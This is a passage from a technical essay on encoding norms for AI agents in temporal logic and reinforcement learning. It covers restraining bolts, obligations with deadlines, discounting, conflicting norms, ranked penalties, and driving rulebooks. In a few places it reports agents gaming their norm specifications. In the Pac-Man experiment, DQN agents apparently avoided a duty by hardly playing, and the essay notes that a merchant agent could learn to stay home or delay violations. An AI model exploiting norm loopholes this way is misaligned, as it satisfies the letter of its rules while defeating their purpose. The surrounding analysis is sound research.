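Logics with branching time come closer, because they can describe other ways a trip might continue. An act could then count as permitted if some continuation includes it and contains no violation. But Governatori conjectures that his puzzle has a counterpart in any logic that counts something as permitted when it is true in at least one legal state. If the situation counts as legal once the agent has made amends for a violation, the violation itself counts as permitted. Avoiding this would require keeping a record of the violation even after the agent has made amends. He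 adds that standard deontic logic has the same problem, so the puzzle is not a reason to prefer older deontic logic to LTL.

A permission that acts as an exception can be written into the violation specification. For the prohibition on danger, the specification becomes ◇(at danger ∧ ¬escort), which has the same effect as cancelling the penalty with a reward. Governatori uses the same technique when he adds "no court order" to the condition of a prohibition.

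The harder case is a permission that depends on another permission. Suppose the legislature amends the Privacy Act so that a person's consent also permits a company to collect personal information. The permission to collect medical information now extends to companies with consent, although nobody has changed the medical provision. In a rulebook, the amendment takes one new rule. In the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, someone has to replace "order" with "order ∨ consent" and check that each replacement is right. This is easy in an Act with three provisions, but a traffic code may have long chains of such dependencies.

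According to Neufeld (2024), implicit representation in LTL still cannot represent exceptions naturally, handle norms that depend on other norms, or account for definitions of what counts as what. However, the algorithm described above suggests that a program can compile all three into LTL if the rulebook is fixed and the number of facts is manageable, although the compiled formula no longer shows how the norms depend on each other.

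### Cases that would separate the two camps

Both sides can now accept that LTL can state the conditions under which someone violates a norm. Neufeld and colleagues cite Governatori for the claim that LTL cannot model norms explicitly, and Alechina and colleagues for using it to model them implicitly. They build their restraining bolt on the implicit approach. It is still unclear whether designers also need a logic that derives new obligations when the facts or the rules change. The Privacy Act and attacked merchant examples cannot settle this, because separate formulas give the right verdict in both.

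A better test would change the rules repeatedly. One team could maintain a rulebook with a prover while another maintained a set of temporal formulas, and lawyers could judge the same cases after every amendment. Governatori's objection would matter in practice if the formulas produced more wrong verdicts as the rulebook grew, but much less if a compiler could keep them correct with a reasonable amount of work.

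Another test would use duties that depend on whether a norm is in force. Suppose the town requires every merchant who is forbidden to enter dangerous areas to carry a map of them. A merchant under this prohibition needs a map even if it never goes near a dangerous area. A prover can derive the duty from the prohibition, while someone writing a formula has to restate every condition under which the prohibition applies.

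Duties that depend on the past would test the other side. Suppose a merchant that has entered a dangerous area must report to the town guard before its trip ends. The violation specification is short:

◇(at danger ∧ ¬◇report)

The normative supervisor checks only the current state, so at the end of the trip it cannot determine whether the merchant owes a report. Someone would have to add a label for "entered danger and has not yet reported", which is the kind of memory an automaton provides automatically.

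## Obligations with deadlines

The merchant breaks the prohibition on danger as soon as it enters bandit country, but it doesn't break its duty to reach the market before sunset until the sun goes down. It can rest at noon without doing anything wrong, provided that it hurries later. At sunset it may still be on the road, where no available action would help. An agent that only checks whether its next action breaks a norm will therefore detect no problem until sunset.

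Obligations with deadlines are common. In *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, Dignum and Kuiper (1997) describe an intelligent agent as constantly monitoring an agenda of things it ought to do, usually before a deadline or as soon as possible.

### Achieving and maintaining

An achievement obligation is a duty to bring something about at least once before a deadline, such as paying an invoice within 30 days. A maintenance obligation is a duty to keep something true at every step until a deadline, such as keeping a new bank account in credit for its first 30 days. A temporary prohibition is also a maintenance obligation. Failing to pay the invoice becomes a violation at the deadline, whereas the duty to keep the account in credit ends at its deadline.

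Neufeld and colleagues give a violation specification for each:

| Obligation | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇(trigger ∧ (¬done U deadline)) |
| Maintenance | ◇(trigger ∧ (¬deadline U ¬kept)) |

The achievement formula is true if the duty begins and the deadline then arrives before the agent has done what was required. The maintenance formula is true if the duty begins and the required state then does not hold at some moment before the deadline has passed.

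The formulas also determine what counts as a violation at the deadline itself. "A until B" does not require A to hold at the moment B becomes true. A merchant that enters the market exactly at sunset is therefore late, and a customer whose account goes into the red on the last day has broken the duty.

### The automaton for the sunset duty

In the full merchant game, leaving home triggers the duty to visit the market, and the violation specification is

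◇(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown))

Its automaton has three states, which can be called idle, pending and violated:

| Current state | Labels | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | at home, sun still up | pending |
| idle | at home, sun down | violated |
| idle | not at home | idle |
| pending | at market, sun still up | idle |
| pending | sun down | violated |
| pending | anything else | pending |

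Every morning starts with the merchant at home, so the automaton moves to "pending". On the short road, the merchant always reaches the market in daylight, so the automaton returns to "idle" and sunset has no effect. On half of all trips along the long road, the sun sets while the duty is still pending. If the merchant stays at home, the duty is pending all day and the violation is certain.

As with the prohibition, Neufeld and colleagues return the automaton to "idle" after a violation. With this reset, a merchant still at home at night matches the second row and incurs the penalty on every step, because the label "sundown" in their game stays true while the sun is down. A merchant that is late on the road incurs the penalty only once. A designer who wants one penalty a day can narrow the trigger to "at home while the sun is up".

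After a breach of a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to its state just before the breach. A customer who has to stay in credit from day 0 to day 30 and is overdrawn only from day 20 to day 30 commits eleven violations, one for each day. But this rule miscounts violations at the start and end of the duty. A breach on day 30 leaves the automaton in "pending", so a customer who is still overdrawn on day 31 incurs another penalty, although the duty should be over. And if the agent breaks the duty on the same step that triggers it, the automaton stays in "idle" and does not detect any later breach. For example, if the merchant must have a guard with it from the town gate to the river but passes the gate alone, it incurs one penalty there and none on the rest of the way.

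### What happens after the deadline

Several researchers, including Broersen, Dignum and colleagues in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004), had studied deadlines by combining deontic logic with branching time. In two 2007 papers, *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* and *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues object that a formula with "until" doesn't specify what happens after the deadline. For example, a customer who misses the date on an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake.

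Their own logic is a version of defeasible deontic logic in which every fact and obligation holds over an interval of time. It uses three rules for the invoice:

1. When the customer receives the invoice, a duty to pay begins, with no end date.
2. If the customer pays while the duty is in force, the duty ends at the next moment.
3. If the duty is still in force on day 31, a violation has occurred.

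If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 and the third rule never applies. If the customer doesn't pay, a violation occurs on day 31 and the duty continues. For the cake, the first rule changes so that the duty runs only from the order to the wedding.

Further rules impose sanctions for missed deadlines. A late payer may owe a fine, which is a new obligation and may need its own deadline, so one missed deadline can lead to a series of new obligations. If the couple order the cake on day 0 for a wedding on day 12 and it never arrives, their duty to pay for it ends on day 13.

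Permissions can also have time limits. A bank may let customers be overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days, after which the duty to stay in credit returns. Governatori and colleagues combine four distinctions (obligation or permission, achievement or maintenance, with or without a sanction, persistent or not) into sixteen types, of which nine make sense. They also distinguish duties from practical necessities. A traveller who wants to go to Rome has to catch the last train at 22:05, but breaks no norm by missing it.

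In Neufeld and colleagues' restraining bolt, the merchant's duty to reach the market lapses at sunset, as in the wedding example. The automaton returns to "idle", and only revenue then gives a late merchant a reason to continue to market. The designer could make the duty persist, as in the invoice example, by returning the automaton to "pending" instead and letting a late arrival end the duty. The merchant would then incur a penalty on every step of the night until it arrived.

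In other logics, obligations persist by default. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) uses a logic that describes a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked again, and locking it creates a duty to notify a manager. Something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable alternative to the present situation. Earlier work by Demolombe and others ranked the alternatives by how ideal they were, but this paper drops the ranking.

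In the published theory, a duty provably lasts until some action makes its content true. This suits a duty to lock a door but not a duty to provide a wedding cake, which the baker would still owe after the wedding. The duty to lock the door has no deadline, so an agent can put it off forever without a violation. The rule for ending a duty also seems too strong, because it keeps only alternatives in which the required fact is false. If the duty is to tell the manager about the door, then once the manager has heard, the definition of obligation implies that the manager ought not to have heard.

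### Early payment and monthly rent

Under the three invoice rules, a payment ends the duty only if the duty is already in force, so a customer who pays the day before the invoice arrives still owes the money. The merchant's automaton works the same way. A visit to the market before the trigger leaves it in "idle" and doesn't affect the duty that begins later.

Some obligations recur, such as paying rent every month. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) developed a logic for simulated societies whose members respond to one another's violations. They explain that an earlier logic of deadlines couldn't represent rent because it ruled out any violation once the agent had performed the required act, so a tenant who had paid once could never be in breach. Their own logic dates each violation and counts deadlines, payments and violations. A missed payment is a violation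 if the tenant has not paid since the previous deadline and there have been more deadlines than payments and earlier violations combined. A tenant who pays twice in May therefore commits no violation by not paying in June.

However, this logic can't represent two deadlines for the same duty at once. By definition, an obligation to pay before a deadline exists only if no new violation of the norm can occur before that deadline. In May the tenant could still fail to pay the May rent, so it doesn't yet have a duty to pay the June rent. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that the June duty appears only when the tenant has paid for May or the May deadline has passed. This matters little for judging the tenant afterwards, but a tenant deciding in May how much to spend needs to take the June rent into account.

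Restraining bolts have the opposite problem. Two norms can be pending together, each with its own automaton. But if both automata respond to the label "pays rent", a single month's payment returns both to "idle" and counts as rent for both months. Separate labels for each month's payment prevent this.

Mellema and Dignum admit other limits. In their logic, a duty to sell both ore and wood before sunset doesn't imply a duty to sell the ore before sunset. They concede that using ordinary "if … then" brings in its traditional problems. One consequence appears to be that an agent counts as obliged to do anything it is certain to do before the deadline, such as eating lunch. They have not established how hard the logic is to compute with, or whether a program can always decide if a formula is valid.

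### Deadlines that may never come

The achievement formula can be true only if the deadline arrives, so a merchant whose trip ends before sunset has violated nothing. This is harmless when the deadline is sunset, but the agent controls some deadlines. In Mellema and Dignum's main example, anyone who drops litter in a plaza must pick it up before leaving or pay a fine. If this rule were a violation specification in a restraining bolt, a litterer could avoid the penalty by never leaving.

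Their own definition gives an even odder result, because an obligation exists only if the deadline arrives in every possible future. If the litterer can stay in the plaza forever, it has no obligation to pick anything up, even if it leaves a minute later.

Governatori and colleagues allow any event to serve as a deadline, as in "I must finish work before dinner". But their wedding cake rule uses the wedding date to fix the interval during which the duty holds, so a prover can't derive the baker's duty to deliver until someone supplies that date. The invoice rule avoids this problem because its duty has no end date.

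Rong and Ding, whose stit logic marks some of an agent's actions as allowed, discuss a loan without a repayment date. The borrower ought to pay interest every year until it repays the principal. Under their definition of "until", a formula for this duty is true only if the borrower eventually repays, but the lender can't be sure that will happen. A weaker "until", which doesn't require its second part ever to come true, would fit better. Rong and Ding translate an undated promise as "eventually, the agent ought to do it". Since the moment when the agent ought to act may always lie in the future, nobody can show that the agent has broken such a promise.

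### When someone else does it

Someone else can usually pay a debtor's bill, but a guest who has promised to attend a wedding has to go in person. A logic of deadlines has to allow for both kinds of obligation. The invoice rules of Governatori and colleagues depend on the fact "pay", which doesn't specify who paid, so a friend's payment ends the duty. Kalala and colleagues write that the agent has to get the door locked by its own action, but their formal rules refer only to the door, so the duty would also end if someone else locked it.

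Mellema and Dignum count only what the agent itself sees to, in the sense of stit logic, and Rong and Ding likewise define duties in terms of what the agent's own allowed actions guarantee. This suits the wedding guest but is too strict for a tenant whose parents pay the rent, unless the norm requires the tenant to see to it that the landlord gets the money and arranging for the parents to pay counts as doing so.

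In a labelled MDP, the choice of label determines who can discharge an obligation. The label "at market" refers to the merchant, so nobody else can discharge the merchant's duty. If the town only wants a load of ore before sunset, the label "ore delivered" lets another merchant's delivery count. The merchant may then learn to stay at home whenever a competitor is likely to deliver.

### Time and discounting

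A logic can classify an afternoon as a violation after it ends, but a planner has to decide at noon whether to hurry. The automaton's state isn't enough to make that decision, because it is "pending" both at noon and one step before sunset. If the sun always sets after exactly 100 steps, the planner also needs a clock. With a 100-cell map and the three-state automaton, the clock raises the number of combinations from 300 to as many as 30,000. The designer can avoid the clock by letting the sun set with probability 0.01 on each step, so that the average day lasts 100 steps. But the merchant then has no more reason to hurry in the evening than in the morning.

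A subtler problem is that discounting can favor more violations if they happen later. Neufeld and colleagues' theorem about maximally compliant policies concerns the discounted count of violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Two missed deadlines 100 steps away add up to about 0.73, so a maximally compliant policy would choose them over a single violation now, which has a weight of 1.

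If an agent gains from breaking a prohibition on the same step as it incurs the penalty, discounting shrinks both equally and doesn't affect the choice. With an achievement obligation, the agent often loses reward early by complying, while the penalty for failing comes only at the deadline, so discounting shrinks the penalty more.

Suppose the merchant must also take a letter to the toll-house before sunset, 100 steps from now. The errand takes one step and gives a reward of −3 whenever the merchant runs it. Missing the deadline gives a reward of −8 at sunset. Each step of waiting carries a 0.5% chance that a landslide closes the road for the rest of the day. Without discounting, the merchant should go at once, because waiting leaves the −3 unchanged and adds a risk of missing the deadline.

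With γ = 0.99, putting off the delivery by one step reduces its discounted loss of 3 by 1%, or 0.03. The added risk that the road closes raises the expected loss by at most 0.5% of the difference between the penalty of 8 and the delivery's 3, or 0.025. The merchant therefore waits until the last possible step, and on 39% of days the road has closed by then. In the morning the discounted penalty is only 2.9, so even never delivering the letter looks slightly better than delivering it at once.

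### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor γ to 1, which makes the merchant deliver the letter immediately. But this works only if the trip is certain to end, and it removes the merchant's reason to earn revenue early.

A designer could instead discount revenue but not violations, which is easy if the agent keeps a separate Q-table for each norm. The agent's plans may then become inconsistent over time. For example, if the merchant will be able to earn 10 in 100 steps by committing a violation with a penalty of 8, it now values the revenue at 3.7 and the penalty at 8, so it plans to refuse. When the time comes, it values the revenue at 10 and the penalty still at 8, so it accepts. The usual proof that some optimal policy depends only on the current state of the product MDP no longer applies.

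Raising the penalty can also offset the discount. A penalty of 21.9 at sunset has a present value of 8 in the morning. But by evening, the merchant would give up almost 22 to avoid a violation that the designer valued at 8. The designer would have to multiply the penalty by about 152 for a deadline 500 steps away, and no factor is correct if the date of the deadline is unknown.

Another option is a small penalty on every step while the duty is pending. In the letter example, 0.04 per step is enough to make the merchant go to the toll-house at once. It also gives a learning agent earlier feedback than a single penalty at sunset. But it turns "before sunset" into "as soon as possible", so the merchant loses the freedom a deadline normally gives it to choose when to go. If the merchant can refuse letters, the per-step penalty gives it another reason to do so.

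Finally, the designer can cap the undiscounted probability of missing the deadline, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did for the drone and the playground. The cap applies equally to near and distant deadlines, but the best policy may again have to choose at random, and the designer must decide how often the merchant may be late.

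## When norms conflict with each other

The short road guarantees that the merchant arrives before sunset, and the long road guarantees that it avoids danger. The designer can set penalties so that either norm takes priority over the other, but still has to decide which one should.

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that two obligations conflict when both are in force and the agent cannot possibly fulfil both. By this definition the merchant's two norms don't conflict, because the merchant keeps both on half of all trips by the long road. They do conflict if the merchant must be certain of arriving on time. A more useful test for a planner is whether some action is best for every norm at once. The merchant has no such action at home.

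### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose a woman has promised Jones that she will meet him and has promised Smith that she won't. With j for "she meets Jones", she has the duties O(j) and O(¬j). Standard deontic logic rules out such a pair by an axiom, but dropping that axiom isn't enough, because three other principles still lead to absurdity:

1. If two things are obligatory, doing both is obligatory. This gives O(j ∧ ¬j).
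2. A contradiction implies every statement, so j ∧ ¬j implies q, whatever q is.
3. Whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. This gives O(q).

Since q can be anything, the woman now has a duty to burn down the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this deontic explosion. Its supplement *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* notes that in standard deontic logic without the axiom, two conflicting duties are equivalent to one duty to do something self-contradictory. This is also odd, because the woman never promised to do anything impossible.

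In the merchant's case, the two duties don't contradict each other, but no road on its map lets it both avoid danger and be certain to arrive on time. The first principle gives the merchant a duty to do both, and if the logic also includes the principle that ought implies can, doing both must be possible. This contradicts the map, so every statement can again be derived.

Logicians can stop the explosion by giving up any one of the three principles, but they also lose harmless conclusions. Suppose the woman also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if she does. She clearly ought to give him the letter, but giving up any of the three principles blocks this inference, which has nothing to do with Jones. The encyclopedia describes newer "adaptive" logics that give up a principle only for the obligations involved in a conflict.

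These repairs stop the conflict from spreading but don't settle which promise the woman should break. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore add a principle that permits the agent not to fulfil the weaker of two conflicting obligations. (The superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic has a similar role.) If neither is stronger, they suggest comparing numerical weights. Their planner uses only the weights. It never derives one obligation from another, so explosion can't occur.

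### Weighing norms by letting the agent suspend them

In this planner, a norm is a pair (w, φ) of a positive weight and an LTL formula. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton moves as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the agent pays w. The violation cost of a norm is

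Σ γᵗ w · (1 if the agent suspends the norm at step t, and 0 otherwise)

and the agent tries to minimise the total over all its norms.

For the merchant's prohibition, this works much like a penalty for each entry. The merchant suspends the norm on the step when it enters a dangerous area, so the automaton stays in "clear", and the merchant incurs the penalty again at the second area. The total penalty for a missed deadline may be larger than the norm's weight. If the label "sundown" stays true all night, the merchant has to suspend the norm on every step until sunrise, because the automaton would record a violation as soon as the norm resumed.

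The algorithm has five steps:

1. Build the product of the MDP and the automata for all the norms, with the choice between keeping and suspending added to every action.
2. Find the accepting end components, in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying every formula, apart from the steps on which it suspends a norm.
3. For each component, calculate the lowest expected violation cost of staying there. The method is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it.
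4. Do the same for the states outside the components, and keep only the actions with the lowest expected cost.
5. After every step, reconsider which norms the agent should count as having suspended so far, and choose the interpretation of its history with the lowest total cost, past and future.

In the third step, the actions that violate the norms least within a component may avoid a state that the agent has to visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz first suggest taking an occasional random action, but in all their tests it was enough to look for smaller accepting components that use only the least-violating actions. The result is a set of permitted actions, and a second program can choose among them to maximise reward, so the agent's goal affects its behaviour only when more than one action is permitted.

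They tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot has up to four norms. It must keep all the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), neither injure people nor allow them to be injured (40,000), and not talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor is 0.99.

With only the cleaning norm, full compliance is impossible because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot suspends the norm from time to time to recharge, since a robot with an empty battery would have to suspend it forever. In the other scenarios the norms conflict:

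| Situation | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that can damage the robot and evaporates in three steps | wait (chosen) | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97 |
| | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass that damages the robot and injures the person on entering the room | leave it for one step | at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| | vacuum it (chosen) | 200 |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | warn, then leave the glass (chosen) | 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
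| | vacuum it | 200 |

The factor of 0.125 is the probability that the person changes rooms on a given step. In the last scenario the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The expected penalty for interrupting is therefore 3.96, and the other 100 comes from leaving the glass on the floor forever.

These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, an endless suspension of the cleaning norm would cost 200 instead of 100, so warning the person and leaving the glass would cost 203.98. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though each norm is as important as before. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of later violations is debatable. They consider using the average cost per step instead, but that measure ignores temporary violations in the long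 run.

Weighing also lets the robot trade risks to people against other harms, such as damage to itself. If the penalty is 40,000 for injuring someone and 200 for damaging the robot, a 0.5% chance of injury counts as much as certain damage. The robot would therefore accept a 0.4% chance of injuring someone to avoid certain damage to itself.

The planner requires all the transition probabilities, and its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each norm adds an automaton and doubles the number of combined actions, so with four norms every movement has 16 versions. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that heuristics for picking the relevant norms might help.

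### Ranking norms and computing the weights

A designer may be sure that injuring a person is worse than damaging a robot without knowing whether it is 200 times worse. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues therefore introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which require the designer to specify and rank violations but not to assign penalties to them.

The aim is to find a prioritised compliance policy, which minimises norm violations in lexicographic order. The first stage keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm from every state, with later violations discounted. The second stage keeps whichever of these are best for the second norm, and so on down the ranking. Each stage leaves at least one policy, so a prioritised compliance policy always exists, whereas a maximally compliant policy may not.

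The agent still learns from a single sum of rewards and penalties, so a program must convert the ranking into numbers before training. The program first runs convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number for each state, the value of the best policy. The convex hull version keeps a set of vectors, one for each policy that would be best under some choice of weights. Each vector lists the policy's expected violations of every norm and its expected reward. In the four-route example, the set contains the long road, the short road and the ore road. It excludes staying home because the long road is better whatever the penalties are.

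The program then picks out the vector of the prioritised compliance policy π\* and solves a linear program for the smallest penalties that make this policy the best:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set

r_i > 0 for every norm i

Here V(π) is the policy's vector, with violations counted as negative, and ε is a small positive margin. The list of weights w is (r₁, …, r_N, 1), where the final 1 is the weight of the ordinary reward. In principle these constraints must hold in every state, but if the agent always starts in the same state, checking them there is enough.

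Neufeld and colleagues applied this to the full merchant game, with the deadline first and the prohibition on danger second. The smallest penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant went through the unavoidable first dangerous area and stayed out of the second, although the route through it offered more resources. Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The number of policies in the set can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small environments.

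It may seem odd that the deadline ranks first and has the smaller penalty. The four-route example shows how this can happen. Let x be the penalty for lateness and y the penalty for each dangerous entry. With the deadline first, the merchant should take the short road, the only one that is never late. The short road must therefore beat both alternatives:

- Against the long road, 6 − y > 4 − 0.5x, so y must be less than 2 + 0.5x.
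- Against the ore road, 6 − y > 10 − 2y − 0.1x, so y must be more than 4 − 0.1x.

Both can hold only if x is above 3.33, and the smallest penalties that work are just over 3.33 for lateness and 3.67 for danger. With a lateness penalty of 3.6 and a danger penalty of 3.7, for example, the short road is worth 2.3, the ore road 2.24 and the long road 2.2.

The danger penalty must deter the merchant from taking the ore road, which earns 4 more than the short road for one more entry. The lateness penalty hardly helps, because the merchant is seldom late on the ore road. It is needed to deter the merchant from taking the long road, though revenue also favors the short road, which earns 2 more. The size of a penalty therefore depends on both the norm's rank and how much the agent could gain by violating it.

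For the same reason, nobody can infer the ranking from the penalties. Like any penalties inside the reward, they also become outdated when the rewards change. If the short road earned only 4 and the ranking stayed the same, the smallest sufficient penalties would be just above 10 for lateness and 5 for danger. If danger ranked first in the original example, a danger penalty just above 3 would be enough, with almost no penalty for lateness, because the merchant already prefers the long road to staying home on revenue alone.

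A more serious weakness of strict ranking is that the second norm counts only when options tie exactly on the first, and such ties are rare in an uncertain world. Suppose a merchant arrives late on 2% of trips by the short road and never by the ore road. If it puts the deadline first, it must take the ore road and enter two dangerous areas instead of one to avoid a 2% risk of being late.

*Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) tested strict ranking with penalties from a deontic theorem prover. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, agents complied with their norms and won most games, but they did not do as well in a more complex version.

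### Ranking with some give

By 2026 Neufeld and colleagues had themselves turned against strict ranking, which they say would keep a self-driving car in its garage for good. They now score each policy by its average results over many episodes:

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ b^rank(i) · f_i

where f_i is 1 if the agent never violates norm i and falls to 0 as violations approach the most that are possible. The agent's own goal has weight 1, norms of rank 1 have weight b, norms of rank 2 have weight b², and several norms may share a rank. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest score is the one that strict ranking would choose. A smaller b lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

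Take the merchant whose short road is late on 2% of trips and whose ore road never is, and give the deadline rank 2 and the prohibition rank 1. The highest possible revenue is 10 and the most entries possible is 2, so the scores are

short road: 0.6 + 0.5b + 0.98b²

ore road: 1 + b²

With b = 10, the short road wins by 103.6 to 101. The ore road wins only if b is above about 24. b therefore sets how much a second dangerous entry matters compared with a 2% risk of being late, so the method still weighs norms against each other. But the designer chooses one number instead of one for each norm. Because that number applies to shares of the possible violations, it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

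Training still uses a restraining bolt with penalties, and the score is used to evaluate the resulting policies. A search program looks for penalties that lead to a high score. For each set of norms in Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, with b = 10. They trained five agents for each combination and tested each agent on 1,000 games. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the longest searches must have taken around 2,500 core-hours. In the small merchant game, the search found different penalties from those the linear program found, but they led to the same route.

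Adding a "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, creates a conflict with the vegan norm. The hungry norm ranks higher, so Pac-Man should eat exactly one ghost. The table compares agents trained by PPO with agents trained by a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values.

| Norms | Training | Games that break the hungry norm (%) | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won (%) |
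|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6 | 1.03 | 82 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6 | 0.09 | 18 |
| Hungry and vegan, blue ghosts permitted | PPO | 4.8 | 0.40 | 86 |
| Hungry and vegan, blue ghosts permitted | DQN | 17.3 | 0.21 | 89 |

The PPO agents resolved the conflict almost as intended, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. The DQN agents broke the hungry norm in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most about 9%. In the remaining half, they seem to have kept both norms by hardly playing, since the duty never came due if their score stayed below 100.

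Neufeld and colleagues also tested other values of b with blue ghosts permitted, by rescoring the agents from the search and looking at the best agent for each value. Raising b improved compliance with the hungry norm only marginally and made compliance with the lower norm much worse. The game score rose because Pac-Man gains points by eating forbidden ghosts. This supports a small b in Pac-Man, but the result depends on how much compliance with one norm must fall to improve compliance with the other in this maze, and that tradeoff could differ in another environment.

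### Leaving some norms unranked

All these methods force a decision between any two norms. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) let designers leave some pairs undecided in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that scores each possible course of events by how badly it violates the rule. The score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed for a speed limit, or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies for collisions. No outcome is ruled out, because a car in a hopeless situation still has to choose the least bad one.

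A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking. One rule may rank above another, the two may rank equally, or the rulebook may not compare them. Course of events x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

so x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, this is the lexicographic ordering again.

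Suppose a rulebook for the merchant ranks the deadline and the prohibition above revenue but doesn't rank them against each other. If we compare the options by expected violations, the short road beats the ore road because it has fewer entries and less risk of lateness, and the long road beats staying home. The rulebook leaves the choice between the short and long roads open, but it excludes the other two options without requiring weights or a decision about which norm matters more.

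Designers can refine the rulebook in three ways: rank two rules that had no ranking between them, merge equally ranked rules into one weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already contains. A company could therefore begin with an international rulebook and add local rules. Designers can also combine weighing and ranking, using weights within a rank and strict priority between ranks.

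Before the car drives, developers refine the rulebook into a complete ranking. The car then uses minimum-violation planning, which searches for the trajectory that violates the rules least, in order of priority. In one test, the planner received false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close to avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. This ranking led to a faster collision so that the car would not be at fault, which many people would not call ethical.

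nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

Later work dealt with how to measure violations and plan with the rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays one metre into the next lane at its furthest point violates "stay in lane" by one metre. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separately scores violation at one moment, violation towards one road user, and total violation, each from 0 to 1.

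*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) turns a complete ranking of the rules into a single score for the planner, much as ordered restraining bolts turn a ranking into penalties. The usual method optimises the rules one after another. With the same number of computing steps, the new method did at least as well on average in 150 ordinary driving scenarios, and better in 13 of 15 versions of a scenario in which another car cuts in. These results don't show whether planners should follow a strict ranking in the first place.

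### What evidence about people could decide

If agents should resolve conflicts as people think they should, these methods make different predictions that researchers could test. The vacuum-robot and Pac-Man results don't test these predictions, because the same researchers chose the priorities and judged the behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that too little is known about how people represent and process norms.

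Researchers could ask people how many interrupted phone calls would justify damage to the robot, or how small a risk of injury would have to be before they accepted it to prevent the damage. Weighing predicts that people switch at some point, and that their switching points fit one set of weights across different stories. Strict ranking predicts that they never switch, and would accept any number of interruptions to avoid the slightest risk of damage. The loosened ranking makes the more specific prediction that, once violations are scaled, people trade the first norm for the second at the same rate as the second for the third, because b sets both rates.

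Partial rankings need another test, since people who can't choose between two options may find them equally good. The test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between the merchant's long and short roads, and the long road's risk of lateness then falls from 50% to 45%. Someone who had thought the roads equally good should now prefer the long one, so a person who still can't choose is treating them as incomparable, as a rulebook does.

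Researchers could also ask what an agent owes after it has resolved a conflict correctly. Under Kasenberg and Scheutz's principle, an agent may leave the weaker obligation unfulfilled, so a robot that interrupts a call to warn someone about broken glass has done nothing wrong. A restraining bolt still records the interruption as a violation. If people expect the robot to apologise, the bolt's record is closer to their view, and the robot needs a contrary-to-duty obligation to do so.

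## When a norm conflicts with the goal, and how much risk of violation is allowed

The merchant's norms conflict with its revenue as well as with each other, since taking the most profitable road violates the prohibition on danger twice. To isolate the conflict with revenue, suppose the town lifts the sunset deadline and the bandits have spread, so the long road now passes through one dangerous area on 1% of trips. The designer can put the prohibition ahead of revenue, limit how much it may be violated, or deduct a penalty from revenue for each violation.

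| Relation of norm to goal | Rule | What the merchant does | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm comes first | minimise expected entries, then maximise revenue | stays at home | 0 |
| The norm has a budget | at most 0.05 expected entries per trip | long road on 98% of trips, ore road on 2% | 4.12 |
| The norm has a price | a penalty of 20 per entry | always takes the long road | 4 |

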